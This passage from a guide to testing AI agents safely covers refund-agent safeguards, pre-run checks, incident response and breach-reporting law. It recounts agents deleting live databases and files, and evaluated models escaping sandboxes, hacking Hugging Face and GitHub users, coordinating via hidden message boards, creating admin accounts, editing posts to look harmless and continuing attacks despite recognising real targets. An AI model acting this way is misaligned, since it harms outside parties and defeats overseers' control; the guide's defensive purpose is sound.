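| *T*₃ | Refund $40 to the customer's card | *C*₃: cancel the refund if the payment company still allows it, or ask the customer to return the money |
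| *T*₄ | Email the customer | None |

The agent might not choose this order itself. The testers can enforce it by replacing the four tools with one that takes the order number, the amount and the text of the email, and performs the steps in the safe order. The test then can't show whether the agent would have chosen a safe order, but the testers could already check that in the sandbox runs.

Suppose the payment service rejects the refund for the cracked kettle. The order reads "refund pending" and the log contains a new line, but no money has moved. The software runs *C*₂, which adds a cancelling line to the log, and then *C*₁, which changes the order back to "paid". The customer receives no email, and staff can look into the rejection. If the software had sent the email first, the customer would be expecting money that wasn't coming.

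If an employee changed the order's status in the meantime, *C*₁ does not change it, and the software refers the decision to a person. The log still shows both lines, which helps anyone who later checks why the refund never arrived.

A lost reply is more dangerous than a rejection. If the payment service doesn't reply, running *C*₂ and *C*₁ immediately might leave the order marked "paid" when the customer already has the $40, and a colleague could then refund it again. The software should first repeat the request with the same idempotency key, and compensate only once it has confirmed that no refund exists.

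On request 17, the saga wouldn't have failed, because all four steps would have succeeded for the wrong customer. The testers need to compare the refund with their list just before *T*₃, when two small database changes can still correct everything. Ten minutes later, *C*₃ depends on the payment company or the customer, and the email can't be recalled.

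## Checks to complete before a test run starts

Every safeguard described so far depends on the test being set up the way the testers think it is. A copied folder may still be linked to the live one, or a monitor may send its alerts to someone on holiday. In four accidents between April and September 2026, agents deleted live data that nobody had asked them to delete, and in each case a check beforehand could have exposed the danger.

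Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists checks for the outside organisations that test its unreleased models. Anthropic published the list on 31 August, after Claude models had reached real systems during such tests. It admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The requirements cover cyber evaluations, in which agents with reduced safeguards practise attacking computers. Most of them also make sense for any agent with powerful tools, though they don't bind, for example, a shop testing an agent that handles refunds.

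A check passes when someone has saved the evidence, such as a command's output or a refused login, and a second person has looked at it.

### No unintended network route

By default, Anthropic wants cyber evaluations to run in a hardened, isolated computing environment without internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model, and the key for that connection stays outside the environment. A small relay program can hold the key and add it to each request, so the agent never sees it.

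Evaluators have to verify this before every evaluation, because people change settings and forget to change them back. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

To check the network, testers can run a short script from inside the agent's environment. The script tries to open a public website by name and by IP address, contact other machines on the internal network, and connect to the mail ports. All these attempts should fail, and a request to the model should succeed. They then run the same script on an ordinary office computer, where the website should open. If it doesn't, the script is broken, and the failures inside the environment aren't evidence that the network is blocked.

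Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the tested model look for weaknesses in its sandbox. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt runs under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This takes a lot of work, so it is more worthwhile for an agent that can run code than for a refund agent with no command line, particularly if the test involves thousands of runs.

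Some tests need internet access. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is adding them to its simulated networks for cyber tests. These controls let testers allow access to one service without allowing access to the rest of the internet.

### No live credentials

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the service for trying out changes. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent found that a login didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but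 it worked for the whole hosting account. The agent deleted the live database with one request, in nine seconds.

Crane wrote that the hosting company, Railway, offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to one project did exist but concedes that customers couldn't easily tell which kind to pick. By both accounts, PocketOS didn't know what its own token could do.

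Testers should search everything the agent can read for credentials, including settings files, old scripts, command histories and browser profiles, and remove every live one they can. For each credential that has to stay, they should check what the provider lets it do, because its name may describe only its intended use. They should then use it to send the live service a harmless request that the credential shouldn't allow, such as listing the orders, and save the refusal. They should never test a credential by trying to delete something.

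### No live targets

An agent can also destroy live data with credentials its user deliberately gave it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a case from July, based on a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. One Prisma function empties and rebuilds a "shadow" database, and the agent gave it the address of the live one instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, then rebuilt the database from outdated instructions that omitted two of them, so those two disappeared.

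A login that works only on the test copy prevents the agent from changing the real database by mistake, whichever tool it uses. Testers can also add a one-row table to each copy that identifies it as a test database, and write their reset scripts to stop if that table is missing.

A test copy may contain links back to the original files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a September case in which a developer told Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well, but the eleventh required the agent to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions (links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk). While cleaning up, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, and 48,218 were live files.

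The developer's instruction was clear, but it didn't help because the agent thought it was deleting a copy. Before a run, testers should search the copied folder for links of every kind and save the result, which should be an empty list. Moving the copy to a machine that holds no live files is safer still, because any link the search missed will then have no live files to point to.

The August accident happened during a safety test. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents leaving files in his computer's temporary folder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Claude to write a script that would confine each agent to its own temporary folder and clean up afterwards. Claude tested the protection by running a delete command on his home directory, which held all his personal files. "The sandbox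 didn't work," Guillemot wrote in a post that PCWPlus' *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot* reproduces. He stopped the command after losing about 700 GB. Anthropic's software had switched to an older model shortly before. Both outlets suggest that this contributed, but neither shows that the original model would have acted differently.

To test whether a guard blocks deletions, testers should run the delete command on a folder of worthless files. They should also look up every invented company name and web address before using it, because in one of the incidents behind Anthropic's requirements, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

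### Backups the agent cannot reach

PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, and the agent's request deleted both. Railway warns in its documentation, "Wiping a volume deletes all of its backups." The latest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

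Railway then recovered the deleted data. Crane announced this on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster.

| Case | What the agent deleted | What people recovered | Where it came from |
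|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | The live database and its backups | Apparently everything | An old backup and outside records at first, then the hosting company's offsite copy |
| Personal website, July | The contents of 22 tables | Most of the data | Backups and other places that held the same data |
| Guillemot, August | About 700 GB of files | Most of his work | Git, the package manager Nix and his work logs |
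| Test copy with links, September | 48,218 live files and Git's stored versions | Nothing, as far as the reports say | No remote copy existed |

The last three rows are based on the developers' own posts, and the September developer's post is no longer online. But the pattern is plausible, because a copy survives only if the agent's command doesn't reach it. Git presumably helped Guillemot because he had copies of his projects elsewhere. In the September case, Git could still list thousands of file names, but their contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable and that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

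PocketOS was also lucky. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer that a deletion made the same way on 13 April was immediate and permanent. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who later deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

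Railway now delays every volume deletion by 48 hours, including those requested by software. Testers should ask their own provider whether it does the same, but they still need a backup in a separate account. To check that the agent can't reach this backup, they log in as the agent and try to list the backups, then try to delete a dummy one. Both attempts should fail. They repeat this with any other credential the agent will have.

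### A timed restore

A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete, or may need a password that only a former employee knew. The testers should therefore restore it once and record how long that takes and how much data is missing.

The drill must not damage the backups it is meant to check. On Railway, for example, restoring a backup removes all newer ones. Railway says its point-in-time recovery puts the restored data into a new service with its own volume, which makes it safer to practise with.

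Suppose the shop takes ten orders an hour and backs up its live database at 02:00 every night. At 14:30, the testers pretend that the database has disappeared and restore the backup to a spare server:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Reach the person who can open the backup account | 6 minutes |
| Copy the 02:00 backup to the spare server | 9 minutes |
| Load it into a new database | 8 minutes |
| Count the rows, open ten orders and make a test purchase | 22 minutes |
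| **Total** | **45 minutes** |

The restored database ends at 02:00, so it lacks the 125 orders placed over the next 12.5 hours. Staff could rebuild them from the payment company's records and the confirmation emails, as Crane did with his customers' bookings. At three minutes an order, this would add 375 minutes, bringing the whole recovery to seven hours.

With hourly backups, the latest copy would be from 14:00 and five orders would be missing. Staff could re-enter them in 15 minutes, and the recovery would take one hour. A server twice as fast would save less than ten minutes, so the shop should spend its money on more frequent backups. The manual work is also likely to take longer than estimated. Crane's newest customers were still paying through Stripe but were missing from the three-month-old database, and he expected fixing the mismatch to take weeks.

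Testers need backups older than the longest time an error could go unnoticed. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies kept for six days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. If a shop that takes 240 orders a day discovers a wrong change after eight days, every daily copy already contains it. The newest clean weekly copy could be 15 days old, and restoring the whole database from it would lose up to 3,600 orders.

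The restore should be a fixed script that a person starts. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Avinash Rajeev of PwC gives similar advice for all critical tasks, such as updating a database. A script performs known steps, records what it changed, and can write an "undo file" with the original state or the operation that restores it.

### A task that the agent can finish within its limits

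Anthropic requires evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which may take them outside the test. In some of AISI's runs in July, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without exceeding its limits. AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. These checks won't prevent all such behaviour, because in other runs the agent exceeded its limits even though it had everything it needed.

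For each task, a person should reach an acceptable result in the test environment using only the agent's tools. In the refund test, this check would expose a request whose order is missing from the copied database. Some requests should be refused, for example because the customer asked too late. Those tasks are solvable only if the agent has a permitted way to refuse the request or pass it to staff.

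The prompt should then state which targets, actions and network connections are allowed. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if a block fails, which would make the claim false. In the incidents behind this rule, testers had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, which may have made it doubt that the systems it found were real.

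For the shop, the prompt could include these limits:

> Refund only the order named in the request, and never more than the customer paid. Email only the customer who made the request. Do not use any other website or service. If you cannot finish within these limits, stop and explain why.

AISI hadn't told its agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Writing them down takes almost no effort, but an agent can still break them. PocketOS had given its agent written rules, and the agent broke some of them and afterwards listed which ones. Crane concluded that prompts are only advice and that the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits.

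### A monitor that can stop the run

Anthropic requires continuous monitoring of the model's thinking, actions and network activity. The monitor can follow fixed rules or be another model, but it must be given the limits of the exercise. If the agent exceeds them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. The version Anthropic built for its own evaluations also blocks the tool call before it runs.

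Blocking matters because people react too slowly to alerts. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the September deletion took 103 seconds, so the agent deleted about 470 live files a second. If someone had needed 30 seconds to read an alert and stop the agent, it would have deleted about 14,000 files in that time. At PocketOS, a single request did all the damage, so even an instant alert after the call would have come too late.

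AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July. AISI found out through its general security monitoring, which was not designed to follow the evaluation. It is now introducing monitoring that tracks each evaluation as it runs and can block actions.

Testers check a monitor by deliberately breaking a rule in a harmless way. In the refund test, a tester can use the agent's tool to request a sandbox refund that isn't on the list of 40. The monitor should block the call, end the run and alert the right person, and the testers record when each happens. They should repeat the check with an email to a forbidden address, since a monitor may cover one tool but not another.

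### A named person to call

The alert has to reach somebody who can stop the agent, cancel its credentials and decide what to do next without asking permission. The plan should name that person and a deputy, with their phone numbers and the hours each is available. A test call answered at the hour when the agent will run is good evidence that they can be reached.

The testers also need contacts at their providers. Crane notified Railway's chief executive in a public post on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether Railway could recover his data. The testers should find out how each provider takes urgent requests, whether their contract covers them, and which account details the provider will ask for.

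### How the number of runs adds up

A small risk per run becomes a large one over a long series. If each run has a probability *p* of affecting an outside system and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such run in *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that 6 of 141,006 earlier runs, or about one in 23,500, had affected an outside system. At that rate, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one run in a series of 10,000 would do the same. For the shop's 120 runs, the chance would be about 0.5%.

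Runs in the same environment are not independent, because one open network route exposes all of them. Agents can also influence each other, as when one of AISI's agents left public instructions that later agents found and used. If the average escape rate stays the same, this clustering makes a batch more likely to finish without an escape, but a batch that does have one will probably have escapes in several runs. Testers should therefore recheck the environment before each batch and stop the whole batch after one escape.

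Testers also can't safely use a rate from someone else's tests. In AISI's tests, 10 of 122 runs were affected, or about 8%, which is roughly 1,900 times the rate in the example. Its agents had open internet access and a hard hacking task. A short trial can't reliably establish the rate either. If the true rate were 2.5%, a team would have about a 5% chance of seeing no affected runs in 120.

### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

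Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. One condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions".

The article covers tests run outside an official regulatory sandbox for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening applicants for jobs or credit. The company needs an approved testing plan, qualified people to oversee the test and, with narrow exceptions, the informed consent of participants. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. After a serious incident, the company must fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test.

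An agent that only handles refunds would not normally be on the list, but one that decides which customers may pay in instalments might be. The condition is harder to meet for an agent that acts on its own decisions, because some actions can't be undone. For example, a company can reverse a decision to reject a job applicant, but it can't recall the rejection email the agent has already sent. Holding such messages until a person has confirmed the decision would solve this problem.

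The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 60 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems, so a company planning such a test should check the current text for dates and scope.

### A one-page plan for the refund test

This plan covers three runs of the 40 requests, with the agent working on copies and using the payment sandbox.

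| Check | What the testers do | Evidence they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Allow connections to the model, the payment sandbox and the mail catcher, and block the rest | Results of the connection script, inside the environment and on an office computer |
| Credentials | Give the refund tool a sandbox key and remove all other keys | A list of what each credential permits, and a refused request to the live shop |
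| Targets | Put the copied database and folder on a separate server, with `.test` addresses for customers | An empty list of links and of real addresses |
| Backups | Back up the live shop every hour to a separate account | A refused attempt to delete a dummy backup with the agent's login |
| Restore | Restore the live shop's backup to a spare server and reset one test copy | A log with times, row counts and the number of missing orders |
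| Task | Have an employee complete all 40 requests with the agent's tools | 40 final results that match the expected ones |
| Limits | State them in the prompt as instructions | The exact prompt, read by a second person |
| Monitor | Compare every refund and email with the expected list before the call runs | Times at which the monitor blocked a planted error, ended the run and raised the alarm |
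| People | Name a person on call, a deputy and a contact at each provider | An answered test call |

With live refunds, the shop can pay each genuine refund only once, so the testers do one run of 40 refunds instead of three runs. They cap the total at the sum of the 40 expected refunds and, if the payment company offers one, use a key that can issue refunds but not charge cards. They also pause after the first five refunds to compare them with the payment company's records.

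Someone who doesn't need the results by a deadline should decide whether the test may start. That person refuses if any of these is true:

- A check has no evidence, or somebody has changed the set-up since the testers collected it.
- The agent's environment made a connection that nobody expected, even if it worked only once.
- Nobody can say what one of the agent's credentials permits.
- The last restore failed, or a full recovery would take longer than the shop can afford to be closed.
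- The monitor can raise an alarm but can't stop a call.
- The agent could take an irreversible action (R4) on a live service without a person approving it.
- The person on call didn't answer.

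## The first hours after an action reaches real people or systems

A test that passed every check can still reach somebody outside it. The testers then have to limit the damage while they know very little about it, and an early mistake, such as wiping the machine that holds the only logs, can make the later steps impossible. They should start the steps in this order:

1. **Stop the run and all related runs.** Until the agents stop, the list of effects keeps growing.
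2. **Isolate the machines and keep the logs.** The logs show what the agent did and which credentials it held, so this comes before any clean-up.
3. **Revoke the credentials.** These include any that the agent found or created during the run.
4. **Trace every effect.** The testers list each outside system and person the agent reached.
5. **Remove the artefacts with the host's help.** Artefacts are the things an agent leaves in outside systems, such as accounts, files and code submissions.
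6. **Tell those affected.** They need to know what happened, what to look for and whom to contact.
7. **Search past runs for the same fault.** If one run got out, others may have done so unnoticed.

The steps overlap in practice, and testers shouldn't delay an urgent warning to finish earlier steps. If the agent holds a company's password, the company needs to know at once, even if the testers have traced nothing else.

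### Three disclosures compared

On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub. Staff stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

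According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing old test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. They saw signs of internet access and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

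Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

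| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside action | 25 July | April for the first three incidents, January for a fourth found later | 11 July for the Hugging Face intrusion, with smaller actions from May |
| Who noticed | AISI's general security monitoring | Anthropic's review of old runs | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI after an alert on 19 July |
| Time to detect | About three days | About three months, and about seven for the January incident | Nine days until OpenAI made the connection |
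| Time to contain | About an hour after the alert | Same day, for tests still running | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began stopping runs, with new launches blocked the next day |
| Notice to those affected | GitHub before AISI published on 4 August, within a week of the alert | Three days after identifying the first three incidents | Same day that OpenAI made the connection |

The organisations reported these times themselves and measured them from different starting events. Still, detection took much longer than containment in every case. An alert on the first outside action would have saved three days, whereas a response twice as fast from AISI's staff would have saved half an hour.

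The causes also differed. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built its tests, had left a connection open. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to be closed. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm that compared the disclosures, warns that treating the incidents as one kind of failure will lead to the wrong remedy.

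### Stopping more than one run

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop its agents. On 27 June, a security tool detected them scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a hacking test, and found that the agents were using an internal server as a message board. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents carried on until a week later, when their heavy use of the server made it unavailable.

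The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems and created a new administrator account. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. After a needless pause, testers have to do little more than repeat some runs, so they can reasonably stop on weak evidence.

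When agents can share what they find, responders need to stop related runs as well as the one that raised the alert. One of AISI's agents, for example, left accounts on GitHub for later agents to reuse. Related runs include any that use the same environment, credentials or model. Finding them all can take time if nobody keeps a list. OpenAI reported that the model family behind the intrusion had been shut down by 23 July, then found one more version still running on 29 July.

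### Keeping the logs

Before resetting the test environment, testers should turn off automatic resets, disconnect the machine from the network, and copy its disk and memory. The usual reset methods, such as deleting a container or restoring a snapshot, can destroy the evidence of what the agent did.

Responders also need records that the agent can't change. In AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. Lowenstein Sandler recommends that organisations ask whether an agent needs write access to anything that may later serve as evidence, and keep independent logs where it does. The firm also suggests a rehearsal in which staff pick one agent task and reconstruct it from records alone. They should be able to tell which instructions and credentials the agent had, whom it contacted, who approved its actions, and which records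 would still exist after 90 days. Anthropic identified its January incident in August, so records kept for only 90 days would have been gone by then.

The logs can be too long for people to read in time. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion and used language models to sort them, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, and the filters didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. Testers who plan to analyse logs this way should try it on a sample before an incident.

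### Why revoking credentials and rebuilding failed at OpenAI

The server that failed on 4 July supplied software packages to OpenAI's agents. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the weakness they had found and removed a login that many runs shared. The rebuilt server started at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

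At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through the new server. Later that day they set up another message board. The intrusion into Hugging Face began three days later.

The responders had repaired the damage they could see without knowing the wider pattern. A different team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people leading the July response didn't know what it meant. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) likewise criticizes the resumption of evaluations before anyone had connected the repeated probing with the shared messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

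The rebuild also did not remove the agents' reason for breaking out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents given the same tasks on a repaired server still had the same reason to look for another way out. Before restarting a test, its operators should be able to explain how the agents got out and why they tried, and should have changed something about each.

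Agents can also use old credentials to regain access. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, including a key for issuing new credentials, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Responders have to replace such a key as well as cancel individual passwords, because an agent that still has the key can issue itself new credentials.

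The second clean-up was much more thorough. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages. They started a full rebuild of the compromised machines and later removed the package server from that research environment. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution. Testers should also replace every credential the agent could have read, because a log may not show which ones it copied.

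### Tracing effects and removing artefacts

The list of effects should cover every run, including those that looked normal. AISI searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, then assessed the harm each of the 19 actions could have done. A useful entry records the time, the outside system or person affected, the account the agent used, what it changed or copied, and whether anything is still there.

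Responders trace artefacts before removing them because artefacts contain clues. OpenAI's agents had stored files in somebody else's account on an outside service. Responders preserved the files as part of removing them, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Through that exchange, the two companies established that they were probably looking at the same incident.

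Further effects came to light later. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, as well as a few more accounts in other evaluations. Anthropic reported in July that an agent had accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data during one intrusion, and added in September that the agent had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Testers should therefore tell the people they notify that the first list of effects may grow.

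AISI worked with GitHub to remove its agents' artefacts, and GitHub also suspended an account that an agent had created. Going through the host is slower than logging in as the agent and deleting everything, but the host can keep a copy as evidence, check who saw or downloaded the material, and find related accounts that the testers don't know about. Deleting material from a fake account would also mean using the account again after GitHub had confirmed that the agent's activity broke GitHub's terms of service. A published package or a leaked password needs further work because copies may exist elsewhere.

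### Telling the people affected

An early warning can prevent harm that the agent has set up but not yet caused. In AISI's case, the agent sent real people files and messages meant to get them to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Someone less careful might have run it on an ordinary computer. A short message saying "don't open this file" could have protected that person even before AISI knew the full story.

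The testers may not know whom to tell. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its report on 30 July, though it has since notified all the affected parties. AISI relied on GitHub to help it notify the users its agents had dealt with. A host such as GitHub often has contact details that the testers lack, which is another reason to involve it early.

A notice should give the recipient enough to check its own systems:

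- the times of the agent's activity, with the time zone
- the accounts and internet addresses it used
- any credentials or data it obtained
- anything it left behind or deleted
- what the testers have already done, and what they don't yet know
- a named person who can answer questions

Testers should send this directly to a security contact, since a public post could reveal a weakness before the recipient has closed it.

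### Searching past runs

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six of those runs. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the runs, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

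Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The wider search recovered all four known cases, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that nothing else happened, since staff may have tuned the search with those cases in mind. Testers can check their own search more strictly by adding a few invented incidents to the old logs and having somebody else run the search. They should also start from a complete list of runs and compare it with the billing records, because Anthropic's first search failed at the step of selecting which runs to examine.

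An outside reviewer can find errors of this kind only if the review is broad enough. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the alert on 27 June and the response on 19 July. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

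### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic said its incidents happened mainly because the prompt misled the models into believing that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The company called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. But it acknowledged that one model, Opus 4.7, had continued after recognising that its target was real.

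Anthropic corrected this account in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had since rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single tool results without the preceding context. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and its behaviour as reckless.

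The correction also affects the most encouraging part of the July report. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When the researchers reran the model, it usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in a separate investigation of the AISI incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to show that its target was a real person outside the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but even with 16 edits it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

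Both sets of experiments used simulated replies, so the models may have detected that nobody would be hurt. The experiments can't settle what Mythos 5 believed in the original runs, but they show that its statements were a poor guide to its actions. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Testers should therefore use network logs and outside records to judge whether an action was real.

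### Who must be told by law, and when

The testers may also have to notify an authority. The law most likely to apply is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It has no exemption for tests, so it covers a breach during testing if real people's data was involved. A breach includes accidental loss or alteration of personal data as well as unauthorised disclosure, according to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*.

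GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR* requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. The organisation must give reasons if it is late, and it needn't report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. A company that only processes data for another organisation must notify that organisation without undue delay.

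If an agent breaks into another company's customer database, that company will normally have its own duty to report the breach. Its 72-hour deadline starts when it becomes aware of the breach, which may be when the testers' notice arrives, so the notice should include the facts the company needs for its report.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches may change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal to extend it to 96 hours and limit reports to higher-risk breaches. On 20 August 2026, the proposal was awaiting a committee decision and the 72-hour rule still applied, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

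California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers that train the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition doesn't exempt tests as such, but it is narrow. Most of it requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of the three disclosures mentions an injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym measured hacking skill, so the exclusion for such evaluations might not cover OpenAI's case, but whether the agents' conduct met the rest of the definition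 is debatable.

The EU AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, generally those already on the market, but Article 60 extends it to tests in real-world conditions. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office. The Act excludes most testing before a model reaches the market, so it is less clear how Article 55 applies to an unreleased model, particularly a research prototype that the company never meant to sell.

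| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does it cover tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation responsible for the data, to its data protection authority and, if the risk is high, to the people affected | 72 hours for the authority, without undue delay for the people | Yes, if real people's data is involved |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | Yes, but few test incidents would be serious enough |
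| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only real-world tests under Article 60 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Unclear before release |

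Testers should check the current text of these laws before the run and write their deadlines into the plan. Contracts with customers, insurers and hosting companies may set shorter deadlines.

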